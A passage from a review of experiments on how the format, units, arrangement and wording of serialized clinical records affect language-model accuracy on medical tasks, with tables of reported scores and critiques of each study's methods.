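Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and models in EHRStruct. They converted tables of synthetic patients into four formats: plain text, text with special characters between the fields, a graph linking items to one another, and natural-language descriptions. Eleven general-purpose models answered 100 questions per task in each format. Some questions required a count, average or sum of a patient's pain scores. Others required subtracting a patient's healthcare expenses from their income, or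 adding the two. These tasks involve the same steps as comparing two lab results, although they aren't clinical problems: the model has to find the right patient, pick out two values and calculate with them.

According to Yang and colleagues, models reason better about a table's data when it is written in natural language, especially strong models such as the GPT and Gemini series. The percent-correct scores for subtraction and addition are less consistent.

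| Model | Subtraction, plain text | Subtraction, sentences | Addition, plain text | Addition, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 11 | 24 | 59 |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 74 | 29 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 54 | 84 | 67 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72 | 88 | 90 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70 | 68 | 84 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 77 |

Nine of the eleven models did better at both tasks when the data was written as sentences, and some did much better. A plausible reason is that a sentence puts each number next to its label, whereas in a flattened table the model may have to work out which column a number came from. Yang and colleagues didn't examine the errors to check whether models had failed to link values to their fields.

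The two exceptions were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which had the best results overall. Sentences made no clear difference for GPT-4.1 but clearly reduced Gemini 2.5's accuracy. Gemini answered all 100 subtraction questions correctly with plain text, but got 24 of them wrong with sentences. Missing data is probably not the cause, at least for addition, because DeepSeek V3 got 96 of the addition questions right with sentences, so nearly all the descriptions must have contained the numbers needed. Gemini may have rounded its answers differently or added text that the scoring rejected, since the instructions asked for a bare number. Without the outputs, it is impossible to tell whether the model's arithmetic or its presentation got worse.

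For counts, averages and sums, most differences between plain text and sentences were modest, and neither format was consistently better. Gemini 2.5 rose from 92% to 98% on counts, while GPT-4.1 fell from 52% to 48%. With 100 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. For two independent samples with accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on a difference is about 14 points. The margin should be smaller here because the models answered the same questions in each format, but calculating it would require the individual answers.

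Yang and colleagues also conclude that the graph format helps models find patients who meet given conditions. On one of the two tasks that tested this, it raised Gemini 1.5's score from 29% to 39% and Gemini 2.0's from 64% to 72%. But it lowered GPT-4.1's score from 79% to 58% and DeepSeek V2.5's from 72% to 26%. A hospital using either of those last two models would have had much worse results on this task if it had followed the general recommendation.

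No format consistently helped the models predict death, identify a disease or choose a treatment. The models could barely do these tasks. Most scores were between 50% and 60% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and many combinations produced no valid output. A model that is close to guessing can't show much benefit from a better format, so this result doesn't mean that format is unimportant for prediction.

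Yang and colleagues compared formats only on synthetic records. They also tested the models on real intensive care records, but the results table for those records repeats the synthetic figures for all four Qwen models on every task. This looks like a copying error, and it makes the claim that both datasets show the same pattern hard to rely on.

### Does the effect disappear in larger models?

Pator proposes that the best format depends on model size and that the ranking reverses somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three unreadable outputs account for the narrative's deficit at 70B, so there is no good evidence of a reversal. The size of the effect doesn't follow a clear trend with model size either. The difference between JSON and the narrative wasn't statistically significant for Phi, the smallest of the four models. Switching from JSON to the narrative raised Mistral 7B's score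 by 19 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 3, although the two models are almost the same size. Llama 3.1 is newer, and differences in training seem a better explanation for the gap than one billion extra parameters.

Llama 3.3 70B scored so high on the task that changing the format could hardly improve its score. That is good news for a hospital that only wants lists of active drugs, but it doesn't show that a model of this size would be as consistent across formats on a task that is difficult for it.

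Yang and colleagues tested four Qwen models of different sizes. On subtraction, writing the data as sentences raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for the 14B model, 25 for the 32B model and 33 for the 72B model. The 7B model gave no valid answers when the data was in plain text and got 12% right when it was in sentences. Within this family, the benefit of sentences didn't shrink as the models got larger.

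Seleznyov and colleagues did find much smaller format effects in large models, but they measured average accuracy on general tasks. Together, these experiments suggest that a larger or better model is less likely to be affected because more of the questions are easy for it. However, Gemini 2.5 scored 100% in plain text and got about a quarter of the same questions wrong when the record was written as sentences, so a high score in one format doesn't guarantee a similar score in another.

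### Predicting risk from serialized records

Researchers also use serialized records to predict patient outcomes. *Serialized EHR make for good text representations* (Chou, Qin and Li, 2025) credits TabLLM, a 2023 method, with introducing the conversion of tables into text for language models. After further training on a few labelled examples, TabLLM's language model, T0, could outperform neural networks designed for tables on small classification tasks. This made serialization attractive for medicine, where a hospital may have few past cases of a condition.

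Studies of risk prediction usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the outcome gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest null result on format. The researchers used the records of 6,739 Stanford patients to predict 15 outcomes, including a long hospital stay, a new diagnosis of lupus and a high potassium level. The language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turned each serialized record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, instead of writing an answer. A simple statistical model then calculated the patient's risk from those numbers.

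Hegselmann and colleagues wrote one version of the records in Markdown, a light notation for headings and lists, then converted it to JSON and two similar notations, XML and YAML. The average AUROC was 0.763 for Markdown, 0.764 for JSON, 0.759 for XML and 0.761 for YAML. The differences are much smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.025 on either side of each figure. They suspect that XML did slightly worse because its tags take up more space. The model read at most 8,192 tokens, so longer tags could leave less room for the patient's data.

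Content mattered far more than notation. The default record was a plain list with the most recent value for each medical code. When the list had the earliest value instead, the average AUROC fell from 0.769 to 0.721, about ten times the range among the four notations. For predicting lab results, it fell from 0.842 to 0.715. This makes clinical sense, because last week's potassium level predicts the next one better than a level from ten years ago.

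An average across outcomes can hide changes in opposite directions. The Markdown version scored almost the same as the plain list overall, but it predicted lab results better (0.859 against 0.842) and chest X-ray findings worse (0.694 against 0.722). The Markdown version also processed the lab values differently, so format alone doesn't explain these differences. Still, they show that a hospital should compare formats on the outcome it wants to predict.

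The null result also has two limits. Hegselmann and colleagues trained the statistical model separately on embeddings of each format, so it could learn to compensate for the format's effect on the embeddings. If a hospital changed its serializer without retraining the model, the model would not have learned to compensate for the new format. The results are also reported as AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a new format raised every patient's predicted risk by ten percentage points, the AUROC would stay the same, but more patients would cross the threshold for an alert.

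Hegselmann and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B, a model of the same family, answer yes or no directly. Without any examples, its average AUROC was only 0.611. They tested it on the plain list alone, so the experiment doesn't show how format affects models that write their own predictions. A conventional machine-learning model that used counts of medical codes instead of text reached 0.777. For risk prediction with plenty of past cases, a hospital may be able to avoid the serialization problem by not using a language model.

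### Presenting earlier measurements

A patient in hospital can have dozens of blood pressure readings and several results for each lab test, so serializing the record also means choosing how to arrange them in time. Fadlon, Dov and colleagues (2025) compared several arrangements in *Decode Like a Clinician*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on hospital data to predict whether a patient would deteriorate or have a long stay. One dataset covered patients with hip fractures at a medical center in Tel Aviv, and the other was MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records.

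The simplest version gave only the latest value of each measurement. A second grouped the values by measurement, for example listing all the recent hemoglobin results together. A third grouped them by time, so that the hemoglobin, blood pressure and glucose from the same few hours appeared together. In Tel Aviv, the AUROC rose from 0.758 with only the latest values to 0.780 with the best version grouped by time. In MIMIC-IV, it rose from 0.841 to 0.903.

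These gains came from a version that differed from the simplest one in at least three ways. It grouped the values differently, gave exact timestamps and included values from eight time windows, so the model received information that the simplest version lacked. Even at the same setting, the two groupings contain different facts. A history length of three means the last three values of every measurement in one version but the last three time windows in the other, so a hemoglobin result from before those windows may be missing from the second. Fadlon and colleagues show convincingly that the model could use a patient's earlier results, but not how much of the benefit came from the layout.

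Two other comparisons by Fadlon and colleagues come closer to testing format alone. In one, they wrote the same snapshot either in a technical style, such as "Hemoglobin at t=12: 13.2", or as a full sentence. The sentences lowered the AUROC by 0.003 in Tel Aviv and raised it by 0.007 in MIMIC-IV, and they draw no conclusion about which style is better. Their example sentence also adds the unit, grams per deciliter, so even this comparison doesn't completely isolate format.

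The other comparison was between times given as hours since admission and times given as a full date and time. The original dates were no longer available, so Fadlon and colleagues made every admission start on the same date. The two versions therefore contained nearly the same information. With values grouped by measurement, the AUROC in Tel Aviv was 0.778 for hours and 0.767 for full dates. With values grouped by time, it was 0.769 for hours and 0.771 for full dates. The differences in MIMIC-IV were even smaller. As in the embedding experiment, changing the notation made little difference.

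The arrangement seemed to matter more when the model moved to another hospital. Fadlon and colleagues tested models on patients at Sheba Medical Center, also in Israel. When the models were trained on Sheba's own patients, the three arrangements gave AUROCs between 0.799 and 0.810. When they were trained in Tel Aviv, using only the measurements that both hospitals record, the AUROC was 0.709 with the latest values, 0.730 with values grouped by measurement and 0.747 with values grouped by time. The two grouped versions again had more content, which may be why they did better. Still, a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere shouldn't assume that a serialization choice with little effect at the original site will have little effect on its own patients.

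As in the embedding experiment, each model saw the same format in training and testing. Fadlon and colleagues therefore measured which format is best to learn from, not whether a trained model gives the same answer when the format changes. To measure that, they would have had to train a model on technical text and test it on full sentences, or the other way round. A hospital faces this kind of mismatch when a vendor updates the serializer but not the model.

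### Separating format from content

A small design change, testing four versions of each history, would have settled most of the doubts about the drug lists. The versions would be JSON and sentences, each sorted either by date or by status. If the model did better with sentences in both sort orders, the format would matter. If sorting by status helped just as much in JSON, the narrative's advantage would have come from its heading. Every version would need the same prescriptions and the same prompt, and would have to fit within the model's limit. Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of control when they changed one feature at a time in a sentence of vital signs.

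None of these experiments reports a flip rate between formats, and average scores are often consistent with a wide range of rates. Phi made perfect drug lists for 75 patients from JSON and for 66 from the narrative. The number of patients whose lists changed between perfect and imperfect could be anywhere from nine, if the 66 were all among the 75, to 141, if the two groups didn't overlap. For Llama 3.3 70B, which had four imperfect lists with JSON and three with the narrative, the number must be between one and seven. Publishing the results for each patient would make it possible to count the exact number.

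The age of the models is another limitation. The newest text-generating models in these experiments are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025. Pator's paper appeared in April 2026 but used models from 2023 and 2024. None of the experiments includes a model released in 2026, so they don't show how strongly format affects the models a hospital is likely to buy now. The drug-list test would be an easy one to repeat first on newer models, since its serializers and synthetic patients are public.

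## Experiments with measurements, units and tables

Questions about measurements are convenient for testing the effect of format because software can calculate the right answers. In April 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a set of such questions called ClinicNumRobBench. It uses real vital signs from 200 patients in MIMIC-IV. Each patient has 1 to 50 entries, which list the time, temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure.

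### The same vital signs in three forms

Nguyen and colleagues wrote every entry in three formats: a JSON-like list of labelled values, a fixed sentence with full labels and units, and text in the style of a clinician's note. For the third format, they used GPT-4.1 mini to find vital signs in real patient notes, extracted the passages containing them, and replaced the numbers with those of a MIMIC-IV patient. They built 2,300 templates this way, many of which use abbreviations and leave out units, as clinicians do.

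The questions cover four operations. Retrieval means looking up one value at a given time, and arithmetic means calculating a quantity, such as mean arterial pressure, from a few values. Comparison means finding when a vital sign was highest or lowest, or when it first crossed a threshold. Aggregation means counting the entries that meet a condition, such as a fast heart rate. Nguyen and colleagues report 1,624 questions in total, but their counts for the four operations add up to 1,424.

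They tested 17 models. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly.

| Operation | Questions | JSON-like | Fixed sentence | Note style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 240 | 100 | 100 | 98.75 |
| Arithmetic | 600 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 93.5 |
| Comparison | 383 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 72.2 |
| Aggregation | 201 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 62.2 |

Replacing the JSON with fixed sentences made almost no difference to GPT-5. The notes lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points on comparison and 16 on aggregation, a net loss of 33 correct answers out of 201 on aggregation.

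Some weaker models did clearly better with the fixed sentence than with JSON. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18% to 32% on comparison and from 16% to 30% on aggregation. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in subtraction and addition, where sentences helped most models but not the two best.

GPT-5's comparison score is oddly low, since the smaller GPT-4.1 mini got 95% of the same questions right with JSON. The answer key may be part of the problem. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode each answered at least 97% of the threshold questions correctly, yet both got exactly 86 of the 96 questions about the highest value and 89 of the 96 about the lowest right. Ties would explain this. If a patient's heart rate peaked at 98 twice, both times are correct answers, but the key may accept only one. The same ties occur in all three forms, so they don't explain the drop from JSON to notes.

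Extra medical training didn't make models reliable on clinical notes. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored higher than the original on comparison tasks when the data was in JSON (27% against 18%) but lower when it was in notes (19% against 26%). A hospital that chose between them by testing them on JSON records would pick the model that does worse on notes.

### Abbreviations, units and the rest of the note

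In their controlled test, Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature of the fixed sentence at a time. They used the aggregation questions and 14 of the models, excluding GPT-5. They conclude that abbreviations and missing units caused most of the loss in accuracy, while field order and separators had a negligible effect. The table shows the loss in percentage points, with averages calculated from their results for each model.

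| Change to the fixed sentence | Average of 14 models | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated labels | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| No units | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Abbreviated labels and no units | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Different order | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Different separators | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The averages support the conclusions about abbreviations and field order. The evidence on units is weaker, because changing the separators did slightly more harm than removing the units. Combining abbreviations with missing units did the most harm, perhaps because little was left to show which vital sign a number belonged to.

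Abbreviating the labels and removing the units explains only a small part of the drop in the stronger models when the fixed sentences became notes. GPT-4.1 mini lost 10.4 points, and these two changes account for 2.9 of them. Qwen3 8B with reasoning lost 19.4 points, and they account for 2.0. In Gemma 3 4B, a much weaker model, they account for the whole loss of 13 points.

Length may explain some of the rest. The notes averaged 1,480 tokens per patient, compared with 745 for the JSON and 551 for the fixed sentences. The extra text could itself be a problem, since a passage cut from a real note can include other things the clinician wrote between the first vital sign and the last. The wording can also change from one entry to the next, so the model can't rely on a repeated layout. Padding the fixed sentences to the length of the notes would test the effect of length, and using one note template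 for all of a patient's entries would test the effect of changing layouts.

### Could conversion errors explain the drop?

The notes might also contain wrong values. Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 converted outputs by hand and found 96 correct. They don't specify whether an output is one entry or a patient's whole set of entries, and this matters a lot. If 96% of entries are correct and errors are independent, the chance that a patient with ten entries has no errors is

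0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

so about a third of such patients would have at least one faulty entry. For a patient with 50 entries, the chance of at least one faulty entry would be 87%. Aggregation uses every entry, so it would suffer far more from such errors than retrieval, which uses only one. This is the same pattern as in GPT-5's results.

Conversion errors may account for a few of the 16 points that GPT-5 lost, but probably not for most of them. GPT-5 found the right value in the notes for 237 of 240 retrieval questions, so the conversion is unlikely to have lost or altered many values. If it damaged all three of the values that GPT-5 missed, or 1.25%, about 12% of patients with ten entries would have at least one wrong value for any given vital sign (1 − 0.9875¹⁰). For aggregation questions that use two measurements per entry, the figure would be 22%. But a wrong value changes the count only if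 it falls on the other side of the threshold from the correct one, and most wouldn't.

Flaws in the notes explain even less of the losses in other models. Qwen3 8B with reasoning retrieved 100% of the values from JSON but only 88% from the notes. GPT-5 could retrieve nearly all the values from the same notes, so most of Qwen3 8B's errors must come from the model itself.

### Counting rows in emergency department tables

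Hospital staff also ask questions about groups of patients, such as how many of today's arrivals came by ambulance and went home. In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on such questions at Mount Sinai in New York. They drew small tables at random from 50,000 emergency department visits in 2024. Each table had 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 rows and 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 columns. The models received the tables as comma-separated values (CSV), with the column names in the top line.

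In the counting task, a model had to count the rows that met one condition. In the filtering task, it had to apply several conditions, including at least one exclusion. Klang and colleagues submitted 32,950 queries, with 1,250 for each combination of model, task and prompt style, except in a smaller test of code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning first.

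| Model | Counting, direct | Counting, reasoning | Filtering, direct | Filtering, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6 | 77.6 | 49.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.4 | 70.4 | 46.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.0 | 72.3 | 35.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.1 | 42.4 | 21.9 | 35.8 |

Written reasoning helped every model, probably because it let the model check the rows one at a time instead of producing a total in one step. Even with reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on larger ones.

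Some decline in accuracy is unavoidable as tables get longer if each row is a separate chance to make a mistake. If GPT-4o misjudged 1% of rows and any mistake made the total wrong, it would get 95% of five-row tables right (0.99⁵) and 78% of 25-row tables (0.99²⁵). An accuracy below 60% on 25 rows would require an error rate of at least 2% per row. GPT-4o therefore seems to have judged each row less accurately in the longer tables.

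Adding rows to a table changes how much information the model has to process as well as how it is presented. A drop in accuracy between a five-row table and a 25-row table therefore doesn't show that the model is sensitive to format alone. Adding columns that the question doesn't need is closer to a pure change of format, because the right answer stays the same. Klang and colleagues found that extra columns reduced accuracy only slightly.

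The format can make a large amount of data harder to handle. In a CSV table with 25 rows and 25 columns, the last row comes about 600 values after the column names, so the model has to work out from position what each value means. Klang and colleagues tested only CSV, so their results don't show whether another format would have reduced the decline. A further experiment could give the models the same rows with a label next to each value. If the labels helped more as the number of rows grew, the CSV format would be contributing to the decline.

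### Writing code instead of counting

Klang and colleagues also asked the models to write a short Python program for the filtering task, then ran the programs on the table. GPT-4o and both Qwen models were nearly perfect, even though Qwen 2.5 7B had answered only 36% of the filtering questions correctly with written reasoning. It could express the questions as code, so its earlier errors evidently came from applying the conditions to the rows.

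The code test was much smaller than the others, with only 50 queries per model. Even a perfect score on 50 queries is consistent with a true accuracy of about 93%. The list of experiments also doesn't include table sizes for this test, so the comparison with written reasoning may not be exact. But code should be less sensitive to table length, because a correct filter works the same way on any number of rows.

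Other models wrote code that the software couldn't use. Klang and colleagues required the program inside a JSON object, and Llama 3.3 70B failed to produce valid JSON in 98% of its attempts. It almost never failed when it had to return only a number. Three smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 failed in 34% to 50% of attempts. Program code contains quotation marks and line breaks that must be escaped inside JSON, and Llama may have failed to do this. If so, a hospital could recover many of these programs by accepting code as plain text. The failure rates don't measure whether the programs were correct.

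Code helps less when a model has to find the right numbers in a patient's note. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MedCalc-Bench Verified, a set of 1,100 patient cases that each require one of 55 clinical calculators. Each model received the note, the formula and the correct values, and either did the arithmetic itself or wrote a program. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

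| Model | Own arithmetic | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53.0 | 57.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 31.4 |

The gain from using code was statistically significant for Qwen 2.5 32B but could be due to chance for the 7B version, and Mistral did worse with code. When Qwen 2.5 32B had to recall the formula and find the values in the note, its programs gave the right answer in 45% of cases. Calculators written by programmers were correct in all 440 cases they covered when given the correct values.

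Yang and colleagues built EHRMaster, a system that plans the steps needed to answer a question, matches the question's terms to fields in the record, and then decides whether to run a program or have the model reason directly. This makes sense for a mixed workload, since a program can add up hospital charges but can't easily judge whether a treatment worked. The matching step, which is the most sensitive to the record's format, happens before any code runs.

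### The same quantity in another unit

The same lab result can appear in different units, such as a hemoglobin of 13.2 g/dL or 132 g/L, or a creatinine of 134 µmol/L or about 1.5 mg/dL. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) measured how well models handle such changes in general word problems. In 1,000 pairs of problems, the two versions differed only in the units of the given quantities, such as 2 m and 200 cm, and both asked for the answer in the same unit.

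Mistral Small 4 answered 98.0% of the original problems correctly but only 69.9% of the converted ones. It went from right to wrong on 288 problems and from wrong to right on 7. Of its errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten, so it had apparently misplaced the decimal point when converting. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and barely changed for three versions of Qwen3.5. Atta-Duncan tested a compressed version of Mistral with its reasoning mode off, so the full model might do better.

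In the same experiment, all five systems appeared to fail when numbers were in scientific notation, mostly because the scoring software couldn't read answers such as 8.23 × 10³. After Atta-Duncan corrected for this, two of the Qwen versions still lost about 10 points, while Mistral's accuracy didn't change.

Models may compare two quantities without converting their units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found that models rely on separate cues from the number and the unit, and that accuracy drops when the quantities are close. In medicine, close comparisons include those between a patient's result and a nearby treatment threshold.

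Running code doesn't fix unit errors, because a program can calculate correctly with a value in the wrong unit. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a language model classify the errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on 940 medical calculations. They compared written reasoning against code, formulas retrieved from a library, and both together.

| Method | Arithmetic errors | Unit conversion errors |
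|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 426 | 204 |
| Code | 91 | 181 |
| Formulas | 318 | 107 |
| Code and formulas | 74 | 83 |

Code removed 79% of the arithmetic errors but only 11% of the unit errors. Supplying the formulas removed almost half of the unit errors, presumably because a formula specifies the unit for each value. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a creatinine of 134 µmol/L entered as 134 mg/dL, which is almost 90 times too high. The counts are approximate because the model that classified the errors often labelled them differently from human experts.

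Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, also found that adding each calculator's formula and expected units to the prompt raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy on the 1,100 cases from 52% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe then gave GPT-5.2 the cases that GLM still got wrong, and estimates from the results that GPT-5.2 would get 95% to 97% of the whole set right. The test set itself contained unit errors. For example, the reference software for a measure of insulin resistance multiplied in one unit conversion where it should have divided. A hospital that writes its own test cases could easily make the same mistake and mark correct answers wrong.

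Models sometimes convert values that need no conversion. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found this among the remaining errors in their experiment, even though the models had the right formula and values. Models can also carry a unit error through the rest of a written solution without correcting it. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted a wrong conversion partway through a solution, and GPT-4o mini used it to reach its final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was largely unaffected.

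### Calculations by models from late 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are one or more generations old. In October 2026, *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested twelve models on calculations that medical physicists do, such as radiation doses and shielding thickness. Many of the questions required unit conversions, and the models had to answer without running code. GPT-6 Astra got every question right, and Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored above 99%.

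The strongest models can therefore do this kind of arithmetic almost perfectly without code, but their rare mistakes can be large. In three of about 2,100 answers, one of these four models gave a radiation dose that was ten times too high or too low. Models that a hospital can run on its own hardware did much worse. Mistral Large 3 scored 84.8% and Gemma 3 27B scored 33.3%.

Nusrat's questions state nearly all the necessary numbers clearly, with labels and units. They don't require a model to find a value in a long record, and each calculation appears in only one form. Given the results, current models would probably do better than GPT-4o on Mount Sinai's tables, but nobody has confirmed this by rerunning that experiment or ClinicNumRobBench with current models.

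Nusrat had models check a colleague's calculation, giving them either the full working or only the final result. gpt-oss-20b wrongly rejected 5% of correct calculations when given the working and 39% when given only the result. These inputs are not equivalent, because the working adds information, but a hospital that wants a model to check doses has to choose between them. Even a strong model can miss errors when given only the result. In a follow-up test, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 6 of 20 results that were wrong because one correction had been left out, although it applied that correction in all 20 of its own calculations. Having the model do the calculation first and using software to compare its result with the colleague's would probably catch more errors.

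### Reference ranges and laboratory results

A model needs the normal range to decide whether a laboratory result is abnormal, and that range differs between laboratories. If the input omits the range, the model has to use one learned in training. In *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025) tested how consistently models do this. In 2024 they sent 726,000 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the normal ranges of a wide variety of tests in a 30-year-old man or woman.

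The study measured the consistency of the ranges by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Its median was 26.5% for the lower limit and 15.8% for the upper limit. With a variation of 15.8%, an upper limit that averages 100 will often come out as low as 84 or as high as 116. The model could then classify a result of 110 as high in one run and normal in the next. GPT-4o was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ranges varied least for tests that laboratories have standardized.

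The requests for each test differed only in the patient's sex, so this variation comes from re-running the model, not from the format. If the serialized data included the laboratory's own reference range, the model would not have to supply one. Format comparisons would also be easier to interpret, because without that range, an answer could change between JSON and a table simply because the model produced a different one.

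The units also varied. For 75 tests, fewer than 80% of the answers used the same unit notation, and Meyer and colleagues excluded those tests from the main analysis. Some differences were harmless, such as "liter" and "litre", but others were not. One answer gave the normal hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, as 0.36 to 0.45 percent instead of the correct 36 to 45 percent. In another, the model multiplied the range for the transplant drug cyclosporine by the patient's weight of 70 kg, which turned 50–200 ng/mL into 3,500–14,000.

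With real records, the model first has to find the right result. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) reports how accurately a language model filled in heart disease registries from patient records at two institutions. Its accuracy averaged 90.1% on ten questions about laboratory and other physiological values, ranging from 72% to 100%. Some of these questions are about creatinine levels before or after a procedure, so a model can copy a result correctly but take it from the wrong time.

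Retrieval was also the main difficulty in *LLMonFHIR*, a May 2025 evaluation of a phone app that answers patients' questions from their FHIR records. Physicians' ratings of the app's accuracy in explaining recent laboratory results covered the full scale from 0 to 5, largely because the model often failed to fetch the relevant results. When it found them, its summaries were generally precise, but it sometimes described values just outside the normal range as excessively high.

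## Experiments with wording, tone and order

Clinicians word their instructions to a clinical model differently, patients describe their symptoms in their own way, and the same findings can appear in any order. Two studies from 2024 used real hospital records to test how such differences affect models' answers.

### Real cases in a different order

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues used the MIMIC-IV records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The terms for using MIMIC data ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4, so the tests of order and wording used three models based on Llama 2 70B: Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM.

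In these tests, the models received each patient's history, physical examination, lab results and imaging reports all at once and had to name the diagnosis. The history always came first, and Hager and colleagues put the other three parts in every possible order. They report in the preprint of their paper that Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18 percentage points between the best and worst orders. The largest ranges for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both on cholecystitis. The best order also depended on the condition, so a hospital would have to know the diagnosis before it could choose the best order.

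Small changes to the instruction also affected accuracy. Asking for the "Main Diagnosis" instead of the "Final Diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points and lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6. These were the largest changes in each direction among twelve combinations of model and condition, so the typical effect was smaller. In their discussion, Hager and colleagues cite earlier work outside medicine in which phrasing changed performance by 8 to 50%. Alkaeed and colleagues mistakenly attribute that range to Hager and colleagues' own study.

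The models often did better with less information. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher with only the history and lab results than with all the information. Removing normal lab results raised mean accuracy by 6.0 points for Llama 2 Chat and 3.9 for WizardLM, but lowered it by 0.9 for OASST. These changes aren't failures of invariance, because the inputs contain different facts, but the gains from removing normal results are still worrying because those results are evidence and shouldn't make a diagnosis worse.

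One likely reason is that the models couldn't reliably recognize an abnormal result. Given a low result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat correctly called the result low only 26.5% of the time. The models could also process only 4,096 tokens, and some records came close to that limit. Current models accept much longer inputs and handle numbers much better, so these figures are a poor guide to how they would perform.

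### Twelve clinicians' instructions

In *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (2024), Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues tested seven models, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on instructions that different medical professionals wrote for the same tasks. They hired 20 people, including doctors, nurses and medical writers, and kept the instructions of the 12 who completed every task properly. Ten of the 16 tasks were yes-or-no questions about a patient's notes, such as whether the patient misuses alcohol. The other six asked for lists, such as the drugs a note mentions.

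The best and worst instructions for a task differed by as much as 0.6 in AUROC on the yes-or-no questions and 0.4 in F1 on the lists. An AUROC can't exceed 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average, so a gap of 0.6 means the worst instruction made the model do worse than guessing. Five of the yes-or-no tasks had only 86 patients each, so a few patients could change those scores a lot.

The study's handling of long notes may have widened the gaps. Most notes didn't fit into the models, so Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues split them into chunks and counted a note as positive if the model answered yes for any chunk. Suppose a note has ten chunks, and one instruction produces a wrong yes for 2% of chunks and another for 5%. If the errors are independent, 18% of such notes would be wrongly counted as positive with the first instruction (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 40% with the second (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

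The instructions may also have differed in more than wording. Two doctors can have different ideas of what counts as alcohol misuse, and a model that follows each doctor's instructions faithfully will give different answers. For the lists, exact matching may have marked correct answers as wrong because they were in an unexpected form.

Only about half of the writers consistently beat the median instruction, and experience with language models didn't explain who did. Some beginners wrote better instructions than experienced users. A hospital therefore can't assume that its most experienced users will get the best answers.

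### Nine changes to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues studied the messages that patients write. They used 61 GPT-4-generated summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They changed each text in nine ways and had four models respond: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med 20B, a medical model.

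Another copy of Llama 3 8B then extracted three pieces of advice from each response: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Gourabathina and colleagues sampled several responses to each original message to measure how much the responses varied between runs, and report only the change beyond that variation. The table shows this extra change in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

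| Change to the message | Managing at home | Seeing a clinician | Tests and referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
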